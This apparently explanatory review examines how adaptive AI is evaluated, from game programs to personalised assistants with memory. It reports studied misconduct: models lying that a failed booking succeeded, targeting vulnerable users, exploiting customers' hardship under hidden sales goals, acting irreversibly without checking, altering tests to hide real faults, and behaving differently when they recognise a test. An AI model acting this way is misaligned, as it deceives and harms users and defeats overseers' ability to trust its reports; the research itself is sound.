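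The knowledge criterion matters most for adaptive opponents. Before the 1997 match between the chess program Deep Blue and world champion Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue's developers prepared openings they expected him to play. Kasparov complained that he had not been able to see the program's earlier games. The prepared openings never came up in the match, but Canaan and colleagues ask whether a person should be able to study a program tuned to beat them, perhaps even its source code.

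How a program sees and controls the game matters more in video games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat the professionals TLO and MaNa in private matches in which it could observe all the visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind then made the program move a camera around the map, as people must, and MaNa won the live match. It's unclear from this single game whether the camera made the difference, because MaNa had also learned from playing the earlier version.

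Critics also objected to how precisely AlphaStar controlled many units at once. DeepMind later limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. A limit on the average over a whole game would have been weaker, because the program could have acted slowly most of the time and much faster in a decisive fight. But a program that never misclicks still has an advantage over a human who takes the same number of actions.

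Reaction times raise a similar problem. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, reacted in 217 milliseconds on average. The typical human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds. But the program's reaction time did not depend on what was happening in the game, whereas people can be distracted or surprised.

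Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a program essentially equivalent to a human being. The purpose of the test determines which differences between program and player a tester should remove. Limiting the program's speed and vision makes sense for comparing strategies, but would be misleading for predicting how people will fare against a program without those limits.

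### Time to find a weakness

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Berner and colleagues knew that one match could not show whether creative opponents could exploit the program, so they opened it to the public for four days.

The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, counting the 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins. Without those games, it still won 99.0%, but people who quit early had less chance to discover a weakness.

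The 42 losses are more informative than the average. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams won at least one game, and one team won ten in a row, as Canaan and colleagues note. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a repeatable way to win. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, and teams repeated whatever had worked before.

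According to PCGamesInsider.biz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told reporters that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. That is a fair conclusion from four days of play, but participants spent an average of only two and a half hours against the program, according to GamesBeat, though one spent nearly 30 hours. The first human win came after about 459 games. If a skilled team needed days to discover and practise a method, it would barely affect a four-day win rate, but it could spread widely in a year.

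The event also can't show how a learning version would have done. Such a version might have stopped the successful team after one or two wins, or its changes might have created new weaknesses. Testers would need to let the same teams return over several weeks and report each team's results by session, because an average over thousands of newcomers mostly measures how the program does in people's first games against it.

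### Opponents that aim for an even match

Many commercial games adjust their difficulty to keep players interested. An opponent might play worse after the player loses and better after the player wins, so that the player wins about half the time. An evaluator can then learn almost nothing about either side from the win rate.

Suppose a program raises its Elo strength by 20 points after each loss and lowers it by 20 after each win. A beginner rated 1200 and an expert rated 1800 will eventually each win about half their games. The useful measurement is the program's strength setting, which will settle around 1200 for the beginner and 1800 for the expert. If the beginner improves to 1400, the setting will rise by about 200 points while the win rate hardly changes.

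An even score doesn't show that the program adapts well, because a program that alternates between playing perfectly and deliberately losing would also give every player a 50% win rate. Testers would have to check whether individual games are close and how quickly the program finds the right level for a new player.

Players can exploit the adjustment by losing on purpose. In the example, ten deliberate losses would lower the program's strength by 200 points and give a player who was evenly matched before about a 76% chance of winning the next game. This is the get-taught-and-exploited problem again, although it may not matter in a game without prizes or rankings.

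Since the opponent is no longer judged by whether it wins, player studies typically use questionnaires about enjoyment, frustration and challenge, or record how long people play and whether they return. These measures can conflict. Someone may keep playing because the game is enjoyable, or because a string of narrow losses makes the next win seem close. Playing time also affects a publisher's income, so a system tuned to increase playing time may benefit the publisher more than the player.

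Games often adjust their difficulty without players' knowledge. Telling players could change the result, because some would lose on purpose and others would enjoy winning less. But players who don't know about the adjustment can misjudge their own skill. A beginner who wins half the time against a weakened opponent, for example, may expect to do as well against other people. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning players to an adjusting or a fixed opponent, telling everyone beforehand that the difficulty may change, and explaining afterwards which opponent they had.

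### Programs trained to steer people

An opponent that learns how people respond can use this knowledge against them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to do this in three simple tasks. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices, using records of people doing the ordinary version of each task. They then trained an adversary against this model, because training it against people would have taken too long, and tested it on new participants recruited online.

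In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, but it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

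The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It put them on the target square when the person was likely to choose that square, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it and so would not see them. Once someone had settled on the target, occasional rewards were enough to keep them there.

The adversary needed an accurate model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but succeeded only 58% of the time against the model of human choices. The adversary trained on human data succeeded only 55% of the time against the algorithm. The proofs about steering learning algorithms therefore don't show how easily a particular program could steer people.

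In the second task, participants had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. The 139 participants made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials when the adversary ordered the symbols, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is a small effect, but the adversary could change only the order and could not see how the person was responding.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The amount sent tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal.

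The selfish adversary, tested on 209 people, returned large amounts at first to gain their trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair adversary or one that made random repayments. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than either of the others. It also influenced people, by encouraging them to invest more so that it had more to share. The same method can therefore help or harm participants, depending on the goal its designers choose.

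Steering someone's choices does not always cost them money. In the first task, a person choosing at random would collect 25 of the 50 rewards on average, and a person who collected every target reward and no others would also get 25. The trust game is clearer evidence of possible harm, because the adversary could keep money that participants had sent in the hope of a return. The amounts were small, with participants receiving $0.40 plus a cent for each reward or unit they earned. All three tasks were short and simple, so the results don't show how far a program could steer someone over months.

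People also differ in how easily a program can steer them. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion* (2026), analysed choices in the first two kinds of task and classed 36% of people as resistant. A measure of each person's behaviour before any manipulation predicted their susceptibility (correlation −0.60). The researchers propose checking commercial systems by fitting a small model to each user's choices and flagging unusual changes. This check could help regulators, but an adversary could use the measure of earlier behaviour to pick targets. An unusual change might also have an innocent cause, such as a user learning something new.

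These results make proper consent harder to obtain. An ethics committee approved Dezfouli and colleagues' study, and participants agreed to an online consent form. Dezfouli and colleagues changed the tasks' introductions to meet the ethics requirements, but they do not report whether participants knew that a program would try to steer them. Telling participants exactly what the adversary wants would probably spoil the experiment. Researchers can instead tell them that the program may try to influence their choices, which would affect the results less, then explain the rest afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

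Testers could also run simulations before involving anyone, to estimate how much participants might lose and set a limit on those losses. In the first task, Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations predicted that people would choose the target 76% of the time, fairly close to the actual 70%.

Studies that are not about manipulation can also need participants' consent. The selfish adversary was trained only to earn as much as possible, and it learned to win people's trust and then take advantage of it because this earned it more. An ordinary game program trained to maximise its score against people could learn the same tactic, so its testers should also warn participants and limit their losses.

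## How the measurement problem changes when the other party is a user

An AI assistant that adapts its replies to what it knows about a person, such as their job, health or politics, is hard to evaluate for some of the same reasons as an adaptive game opponent. It shares the difficulties that come from adaptation itself, but not those that arise because the two sides in a game have opposing goals.

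### What carries over

The throw-counting program had an exploitability of 0 or 1 depending on when the tester froze it. Likewise, testing an assistant with an empty memory covers only one of its many possible states. Yet most tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, use that state. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then put the same personal questions to several models with and without each student's history, and the history often made the replies more agreeable. A test without any history may therefore underestimate sycophancy in ordinary use.

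An average over users can mislead, just as a poker program's average winnings can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged their habit, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. A random sample of 38 people would miss a 2% group entirely about 46% of the time.

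The choice of test users matters as much as the choice of opponents in a tournament. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in a model's conversations about public policy. With real participants, 30.3% of replies contained such cues when the researchers told the model to manipulate, and 8.8% when they did not. Both rates were higher with simulated participants, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from people.

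Users also adapt. They learn which requests work, and they may come to rely on the assistant for decisions they used to make alone. Their goals can change too, whereas a poker player's goal rarely changes during a match. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some. If the assistant places the order, it fails by Alice's earlier standard but passes by her later one.

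### No opposing scores and no game value

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, but an assistant that treats two users very differently may be doing what both of them want. How differently it treats them therefore doesn't show whether anyone is worse off.

Conversations with users also have no equivalent of the game value. No reply to someone who is thinking of leaving their job guarantees a particular result, so the tester has to choose a baseline.

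Developers can easily collect approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, but what users approve of may differ from what is good for them. In another of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

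### Approval that the assistant can change

A user's approval is an even less reliable measure if the assistant can change what the user approves of. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but becomes a believer and wants more once he is shown one. Bob rates each showing at −100 by his original preferences and at +100 by his new ones. If the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times, the total depends on which preferences are used to rate each showing.

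| Preferences used to judge all ten showings | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob's preferences before the first showing | −1,000 |
| Bob's preferences at the moment of each showing | +800 |
| Bob's preferences after the last showing | +1,000 |

A system trained to maximise approval at each moment would convert Bob whenever it had at least three steps, because his later approval would outweigh his initial dislike. The result would look even better if Bob were asked at the end.

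Relying on Bob's original preferences isn't always right either. If he had started as a believer, a system that followed those preferences would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him long after he became miserable.

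The paper compares eight rules for deciding which preferences count. Every rule either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. One cautious rule requires that the person would rate the system's behaviour as at least as good as doing nothing, under any preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only a system that does nothing satisfies this rule.

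The length of a test also matters. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so a short test would count it as a success. Longer tests can catch this delayed harm. But training a system to maximise approval over a longer period can also reward it for slowly changing the user, so lengthening the test is safer than lengthening that period.

### What could replace exploitability

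One possible substitute for exploitability is the worst harm to anyone in a stated class of users. Another is the most that memory adds to the harm, compared with the same model without memory:

$$\text{worst-case harm} = \max_{u \in C} H(A, u)$$

$$\text{harm added by memory} = \max_{u \in C}\,\bigl[H(A, u) - H(A_0, u)\bigr]$$

Here C is the class of users, A is the assistant, $A_0$ is the same model without memory, and H is a measure of harm that does not rely on approval, such as independent reviewers' ratings of the advice.

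The tester has to limit the class of users. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors has only three possible throws, but a user can do almost anything with an answer, and for any assistant, we can imagine a user who would come to harm using it. A usable class might be adults who mention debt and ask about a loan. The tester can still only sample that class, and the worst result in a large sample will be partly bad luck, so the tester should repeat the test for the users who did worst.

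Comparing the assistant with the same model without memory is easier, and it excludes faults unrelated to personalisation. But it has the weakness described earlier for poker blueprints, where a bad starting point makes any change look safe. An empty memory is also an imperfect control, because some models in Jain and colleagues' study became more agreeable even after an artificial conversation containing nothing about the user. To isolate the effect of knowing the user, a tester also needs a run with an unrelated history of similar length.

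| Measure in games | Nearest equivalent for an assistant | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Population return | Average outcome over a stated set of users | The tester must also choose which outcome to measure |
| Exploitation gain | Improvement for one user from personalisation | The user may share the gain |
| Exploitability | Worst-case harm over a stated class of users | The tester can't search every possible user |
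| Game value | Result of the same model without memory | This baseline guarantees nothing |

Suppose a developer tests a memory feature on 100 users. Five of them plan to put their savings into a risky investment and like being encouraged. The assistant remembers this and encourages them. The other 95 get slightly better advice because the assistant knows their circumstances. Reviewers judge whether the advice is sound without knowing which version of the assistant wrote each reply.

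| | Approved replies, without memory | Approved replies, with memory | Sound advice, without memory | Sound advice, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 users | 70% | 76% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 users | 60% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Average of all 100 | 69.5% | 76.7% | 80% | 81.3% |

Average approval rises by about 7 points. Average soundness rises too, so even a developer who measured soundness would miss the 50 points of harm that memory adds for the worst-served users if they looked only at the average. Complaints wouldn't reveal it either, because the five people receiving bad advice are now the most satisfied. A random sample of 20 people from a large population with the same proportions would include none of this group about 36% of the time.

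### Who is steering whom

In a zero-sum game, exploitability includes the damage an opponent can do by manipulating an agent. With an assistant, a user or a third party may manipulate the assistant, or the assistant may manipulate the user, and who is harmed depends on who manipulates whom.

A user might plant false facts in an assistant's memory to get help it would normally refuse, and that help may harm other people. Williams and colleagues point out that users could also train a model through feedback or memory, even by accident, to behave harmfully only with them. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can cause a model to give false information to other users.

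The third party is often the business that runs the assistant. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no sales goal, and kept the cases where its preference was clear. They then added an instruction, hidden from the customer, to promote the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts without the instruction, but once instructed, it used the customer's money trouble as a reason to take the voucher.

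To check whether models targeted vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with a version that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Suppose the sales goal raises the share of replies that use the customer's situation as leverage from 1% to 20% when money is tight, and from 1% to 9% when it is not. The targeting effect is the difference between these increases, 19 − 8 = 11 percentage points. Across nine open models, the actual effect was 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 points for anxiety, but customers who said they knew little about the subject were targeted slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

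Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. The experiment used written messages in place of real customers, so it measures what the assistants tried to do, not how many people would have taken the voucher.

A single safety score would mix these risks together. Nobody could steer an assistant through its memory if it ignored everything users told it, but it could still sell them the wrong ticket. The Stackelberg results for learning opponents limit only how much a planner can gain, so they don't show how much a user can lose.

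### When the assistant recognises a test

An assistant that adapts to whoever it is talking to may treat a tester as a different kind of user, even without intending to deceive. When 2% of simulated users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues' model learned to target them, but it scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity because the test questions did not resemble those users' messages.

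Many models can also distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between benchmark questions and real conversations, though part of this difference may only reflect the style of benchmark questions. At least 93.9% of the models' replies made no mention of being tested.

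A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after the conversation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate at which they mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, to check whether existing tools could detect that recognition from the model's internal activity. None of the tools did so reliably.

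A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently, and when it does, it may behave better or worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and telling it a false purpose for the test worsened them.

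Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one exercise saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single exercise. Together with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, they mean a tester can't correct for a model recognizing a test by marking every good result down by a fixed amount.

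Memory probably makes the problem worse. An account with no history is a clue that the conversation is a test, and an invented history may contain other clues. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking real past conversations, with the users' identities removed, and having a new model write the next reply. The requests are genuine and harder to recognise as a test. But the earlier messages are fixed and the user was responding to an older model, so replaying them can't show how the new model would influence a person over many exchanges.

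### The case against the analogy

A sceptic can object that comparing users with opponents is misleading, because most adaptation to users is cooperative and wanted. For example, someone who mentions a nut allergy wants recipes without nuts. A system can even be meant to influence its users, as Carroll and colleagues say of teaching assistants and therapy chatbots. An evaluator using methods built for poker would count these benefits as warning signs.

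Caution can also prevent useful adaptation. Li and Huang's cautious poker agent failed to profit from nearly half of its flawed opponents. An assistant held to a similar standard might forget the user's allergy to avoid ever misusing the information.

Some of the evidence above supports the sceptic. GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when Jain and colleagues gave it users' histories. In the airline example, the model gave good advice to a customer in difficulty until the business told it to do otherwise. Williams and colleagues' models became manipulative after training on ratings that rewarded manipulation, so their results don't show that personalisation is harmful when developers train for something better.

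Several of the measurement problems don't depend on conflict, though game results give no reason to expect assistants to harm their users. For example, a maths tutor designed only to teach might adjust its hints to each pupil. If it wrongly classes five pupils in a hundred as weak and gives them only easy problems, a test that starts the tutor with an empty memory will miss the mistake, and the class average may still rise. Those pupils may enjoy the easy problems and rate the tutor highly.

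Adaptation can also start or stop being cooperative without any change to the model. In the airline example, one sentence from the business, which the customer could not see, was enough to make the difference. A tester who found the assistant helpful without that sentence would have to test it again with the sentence included.

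## Tests of AI assistants with constructed or simulated users

Researchers can study how an assistant adapts to its users without involving real users. They invent a user, write a history for them, and ask the model the same question with and without that history. Suppose the history includes a remark that index funds are a scam, and the question is how people usually save for retirement. If the model consistently recommends index funds without the history and omits them with it, the history caused the difference. In some studies, a second model also plays the user, either to continue the conversation or to rate the replies.

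### Cases chosen because models fail them

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models lists of 4 to 16 facts about an imaginary user, placed where commercial assistants put their stored memories. In 200 cases, some of the memories were irrelevant to the question, and a reply failed if it used them anyway. In another 200, the question called for an objective answer, and a reply failed if it deferred to a belief or self-image in the memories. A further 100 cases could be answered well only by using the memories, which exposed models that ignored them.

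| Model | Irrelevant memories leak into the reply | Sycophancy | Fails to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The medians are not everyday failure rates, mainly because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail. One model wrote a set of memories and a question, then produced variations on them. Another model scored how badly three target models failed on each variation, and the search focused on the variations that caused the worst failures. The researchers then tried the top cases on three further models and removed those that caused failures only in the original targets. They also removed near-duplicates, and people discarded cases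 that seemed unnatural. Of 875 leakage cases, 251 remained after the model checks and 204 after the human check. For sycophancy, the numbers were 660, 441 and 206.

Testing a model only on conversations that a similar model failed can inflate its failure rate. Suppose memories cause a model to fail in 2 of every 100 ordinary conversations. If testers keep only the failed conversations and give them to a similar model, it may fail nearly all of them, even though it also fails in only about 2% of ordinary conversations. In a check on five models, the second round of model testing alone raised leakage failures by about 15 percentage points. It raised sycophancy failures by only about 3 points, because the models were already failing most of those cases.

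The scoring also raises the failure rates. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times, and a case counted as failed if any of the three replies failed. With a single reply, the median failure rates are 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy. Counting the worst of three replies makes sense for someone who uses an assistant often, but the resulting rate is not the chance that a given reply fails.

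Two controls show that the memories caused most of the failures. In one, the researchers took a sample of 50 cases and gave each imaginary user someone else's memories. The rate of sycophancy failures fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%, so the content of the memories mattered, not just their presence. But the original pairs of memories and questions came from a search for failures and the swapped pairs did not, so the size of the drop is specific to these cases.

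In the other control, five models answered the sycophancy questions without any memories and still failed about 30% of the time. Some of these failures may be spurious, because the model that judged the replies was still given the memories and may have penalised replies that agreed with the user by coincidence.

Restricting which memories an assistant receives can reduce some failures but increase others. When the researchers passed on only memories that closely matched the question in meaning, average leakage failures fell from 50% to 0 and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures on the cases that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%.

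### Profiles and past conversations

An assistant may have a profile that summarizes the user, or excerpts from what the user said in past conversations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested the two separately and together in 13 models. Their profiles listed ten attributes, including age, job, health and preferences. They took some profiles from Reddit posts and generated the rest. A model wrote all the past conversations, which were on a similar subject to the test question but did not answer it.

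The table gives average scores out of 100 across the 13 models. Higher is better.

| What the score measures | No history | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Mentioning options useful to this user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting the user's opinions | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile did most of the damage. Combining it with past conversations was less harmful than adding the two separate effects would suggest.

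The first row makes the problem look worse than it is. A model with no history scores 100 because it has no personal details to mention. On standard maths and knowledge questions, a profile lowered the share of correct answers by at most 4.3% in the three models tested. The models often mentioned the user's life for no good reason, but this rarely made their answers wrong.

For the second row, Wang and colleagues pooled the options that models suggested for 100 advice questions, about 20 options per question, and marked which would be useful to each of 50 imaginary users. Leaving out unsuitable options therefore didn't lower a model's score. A reply that gave only the three best options would still score worse than one that listed a dozen, though many people would prefer the shorter list. More worryingly, the useful options that models left out varied with user attributes such as gender,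 age and physical health.

The sycophancy result has the best causal evidence. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in each profile, for example from favouring A to favouring B, 94.8% of the replies switched sides. Models differed widely in how far they went along with the user's opinions. Adding a profile lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for resisting those opinions from 55.1 to 0.9, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 99.5 to 64.6.

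Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether it needed the user's history raised its score for leaving out irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for mentioning useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. A reply that never mentions the user's profile may therefore still be shaped by it.

### Adviser or debating partner

Knowing a user's personality may affect a model differently from knowing the user's opinions. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models using descriptions of 500 imaginary people, which GPT-4o wrote from randomly drawn traits such as age, education, income level and personality. Each model answered questions with and without one of these descriptions. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two replies, for example by judging which was more emotionally supportive.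 If the description made no difference, GPT-4o-mini would pick the personalised reply about half the time.

| The personalised reply was judged... | Personal advice | Moral judgement | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More emotionally supportive | 66% | 64% | Not compared |
| More hesitant or deferential | 70% | 68% | Not compared |
| More accepting of how the user framed the problem | 27% | 51% | Not compared |
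| More open to the user's position | Not compared | Not compared | 70% |

Personalisation made the models warmer when they gave advice, but also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. When they debated, it made them more willing to concede. Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role, which was adviser in the first two columns and peer in the third. An evaluator who averaged the 27% and the 70% would get about 49% and might conclude that personalisation has no effect on deference.

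The role is only one possible explanation, because the advice and debate tests also used different questions and measures, and the user in the debates declared strong agreement or disagreement. A cleaner test would change only the role. A model that questions the user's view of a problem also isn't always showing independent judgement. Kelley and Riedl describe models reinterpreting problems in terms of the user's traits. A model that wrongly blamed someone's difficulty at work on their anxious personality would count as challenging their framing.

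A control with neutral text did rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra text changes the reply. In debates with Qwen3 235B where the user disagreed, the judge found the reply more open half the time when neutral text was added, and 83.5% of the time when only basic demographic facts were added.

Descriptions had a weaker effect in longer exchanges. Over ten rounds of argument, again with Qwen3 235B, the description alone did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often, but it did so when the opponent also worked invented personal experiences into the arguments. That version changed both the arguments and what the model knew about the user, so it is unclear which change mattered.

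### Notes an assistant writes for itself

In the experiments described so far, the researchers supplied the memories, much as a tester freezes a game program. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) also tested how models update their memories. The models wrote their own notes after harmless sessions, and the researchers loaded those notes into new sessions with different tasks.

In the main experiment, the model did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the scripted user told it not to keep asking. Later, the model faced one of 200 simulated high-stakes situations, such as making a large payment, in which looking around would reveal a reason to check with the user first. The table shows how often each model took an irreversible action without checking.

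| Model | No memory | Transcript of the earlier session | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 behaved almost perfectly without memory but worst of all with its own notes. Fable 5 did far better, but its notes still made it about six times as likely to act without checking.

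Part of the problem is that the models overgeneralized when they wrote the notes. Liang and colleagues rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. In one, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", although the user had said so only about a trivial chore. But reading the notes isn't enough to predict the harm, because even those that looked narrowest led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

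Memory of earlier sessions could make a model too flattering or too critical. After sessions in which a user asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 55% of the time when the user had supposedly written it, up from 21%. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, after sessions in which a user complained about uncritical feedback. A test that measured only flattery might have counted this second change as an improvement.

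In another experiment, models first repaired software tests that were outdated and needed changing. They were then given correct tests that had caught a real fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. With its notes from ten repair sessions, Sonnet 5 responded in 82% of attempts by altering the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without memory. Fable 5 did so in 5%, though it refused to continue in 39% of sessions.

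These rates also depend on the researchers' choices. They designed the situations to bring out harm, and the note about confirmation was usually the only thing in memory. When the memory file already held about 2,300 characters on unrelated interests, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, because fewer of its notes stated a general rule. Three other Claude models showed no consistent drop. Each figure in the software experiment comes from only six sequences of notes, which may explain why Opus 4.8 hid 41% of faults after ten sessions but only 18% after fifteen.

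### Training on simulated approval

The studies above test finished models, whereas Williams and colleagues (2024) studied what training might do. In their experiments, a model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of simulated users who would reward it. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The model being trained, usually the small Llama 3 8B, learned from the best- and worst-rated conversations, then talked to more users, repeating this cycle for several rounds. Larger models, up to Gemma 2 27B, also learned harmful behaviour in experiments where every user rewarded it.

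The standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which missed the model's targeting of the 2% of users, could also make a failed fix look successful. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, and in some runs these made up as much as 75% of it. This barely reduced the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on those tests.

The researchers assumed that vulnerable users exist, since they chose the simulated users' backgrounds and how those users would rate replies. The experiment shows what a model can learn if a few people reward bad advice, but not how many people do.

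Later studies have found related problems without training a model on user feedback. PersistBench and Wang and colleagues tested ordinary released models, and the users in *The Memory Trap* never rewarded a harmful reply. These studies therefore don't show whether training a current model on user feedback would produce the same targeting. Harm to 2% of users would also barely change their average failure rates.

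### Judging with another model

A model judge can score thousands of replies cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Pulipaka and colleagues had a person score some of the same replies as their judge, Kimi K2 Thinking. Their published agreement rates imply that, of 52 leakage replies, the judge marked 25 as failures and the person marked 20, with 17 in common. Of 50 sycophancy replies, the judge marked 30 as failures and the person marked 31, with 25 in common. The judge was therefore somewhat strict about leakage and close to the person's total for sycophancy, but the two often disagreed about individual replies.

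Comparing replies with and without a history removes part of this error. For example, a judge might catch 80% of real failures and wrongly flag 20% of good replies. If a history raises the true failure rate from 10% to 50%, the measured rate rises from 26% to 50%. This 24-point increase understates the true increase of 40 points, but it correctly shows that the history made failures more common.

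The comparison can still mislead if the judge makes different mistakes in the two conditions. A judge might count every mention of the user's life as irrelevant, which would produce errors only when there is a history. A judge prone to flattery might mistake a sycophantic reply for ordinary politeness. Using a model to judge its own replies adds to this risk. Kimi K2 Thinking helped select the cases in PersistBench and was one of the 18 models tested, although it judged its own replies to be failures in 97% of the sycophancy cases. Sonnet 4.6 judged its own feedback on arguments and maths solutions in Liang and colleagues' study.

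Some human checks of a judge's scores provide stronger evidence than others. For Wang and colleagues' measures of irrelevant details and sycophancy, six people reviewed the judge's scores and explanations and approved between 85% and 90% of them as sound. This is weaker evidence than if they had scored the replies independently, because a reviewer might accept a doubtful score when the explanation is plausible.

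Some results in *The Memory Trap* don't depend on a judge's opinion. Liang and colleagues ran the altered test against the faulty program to find out whether a model had hidden a software fault. They compared the model's grades for mathematical proofs with reference grades. These are the study's most reliable measurements, but personal advice rarely has an answer that a program can check.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

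Two studies in 2026 compared simulated users with real ones in the same customer-service test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. GPT-5.2, the assistant in both cases, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

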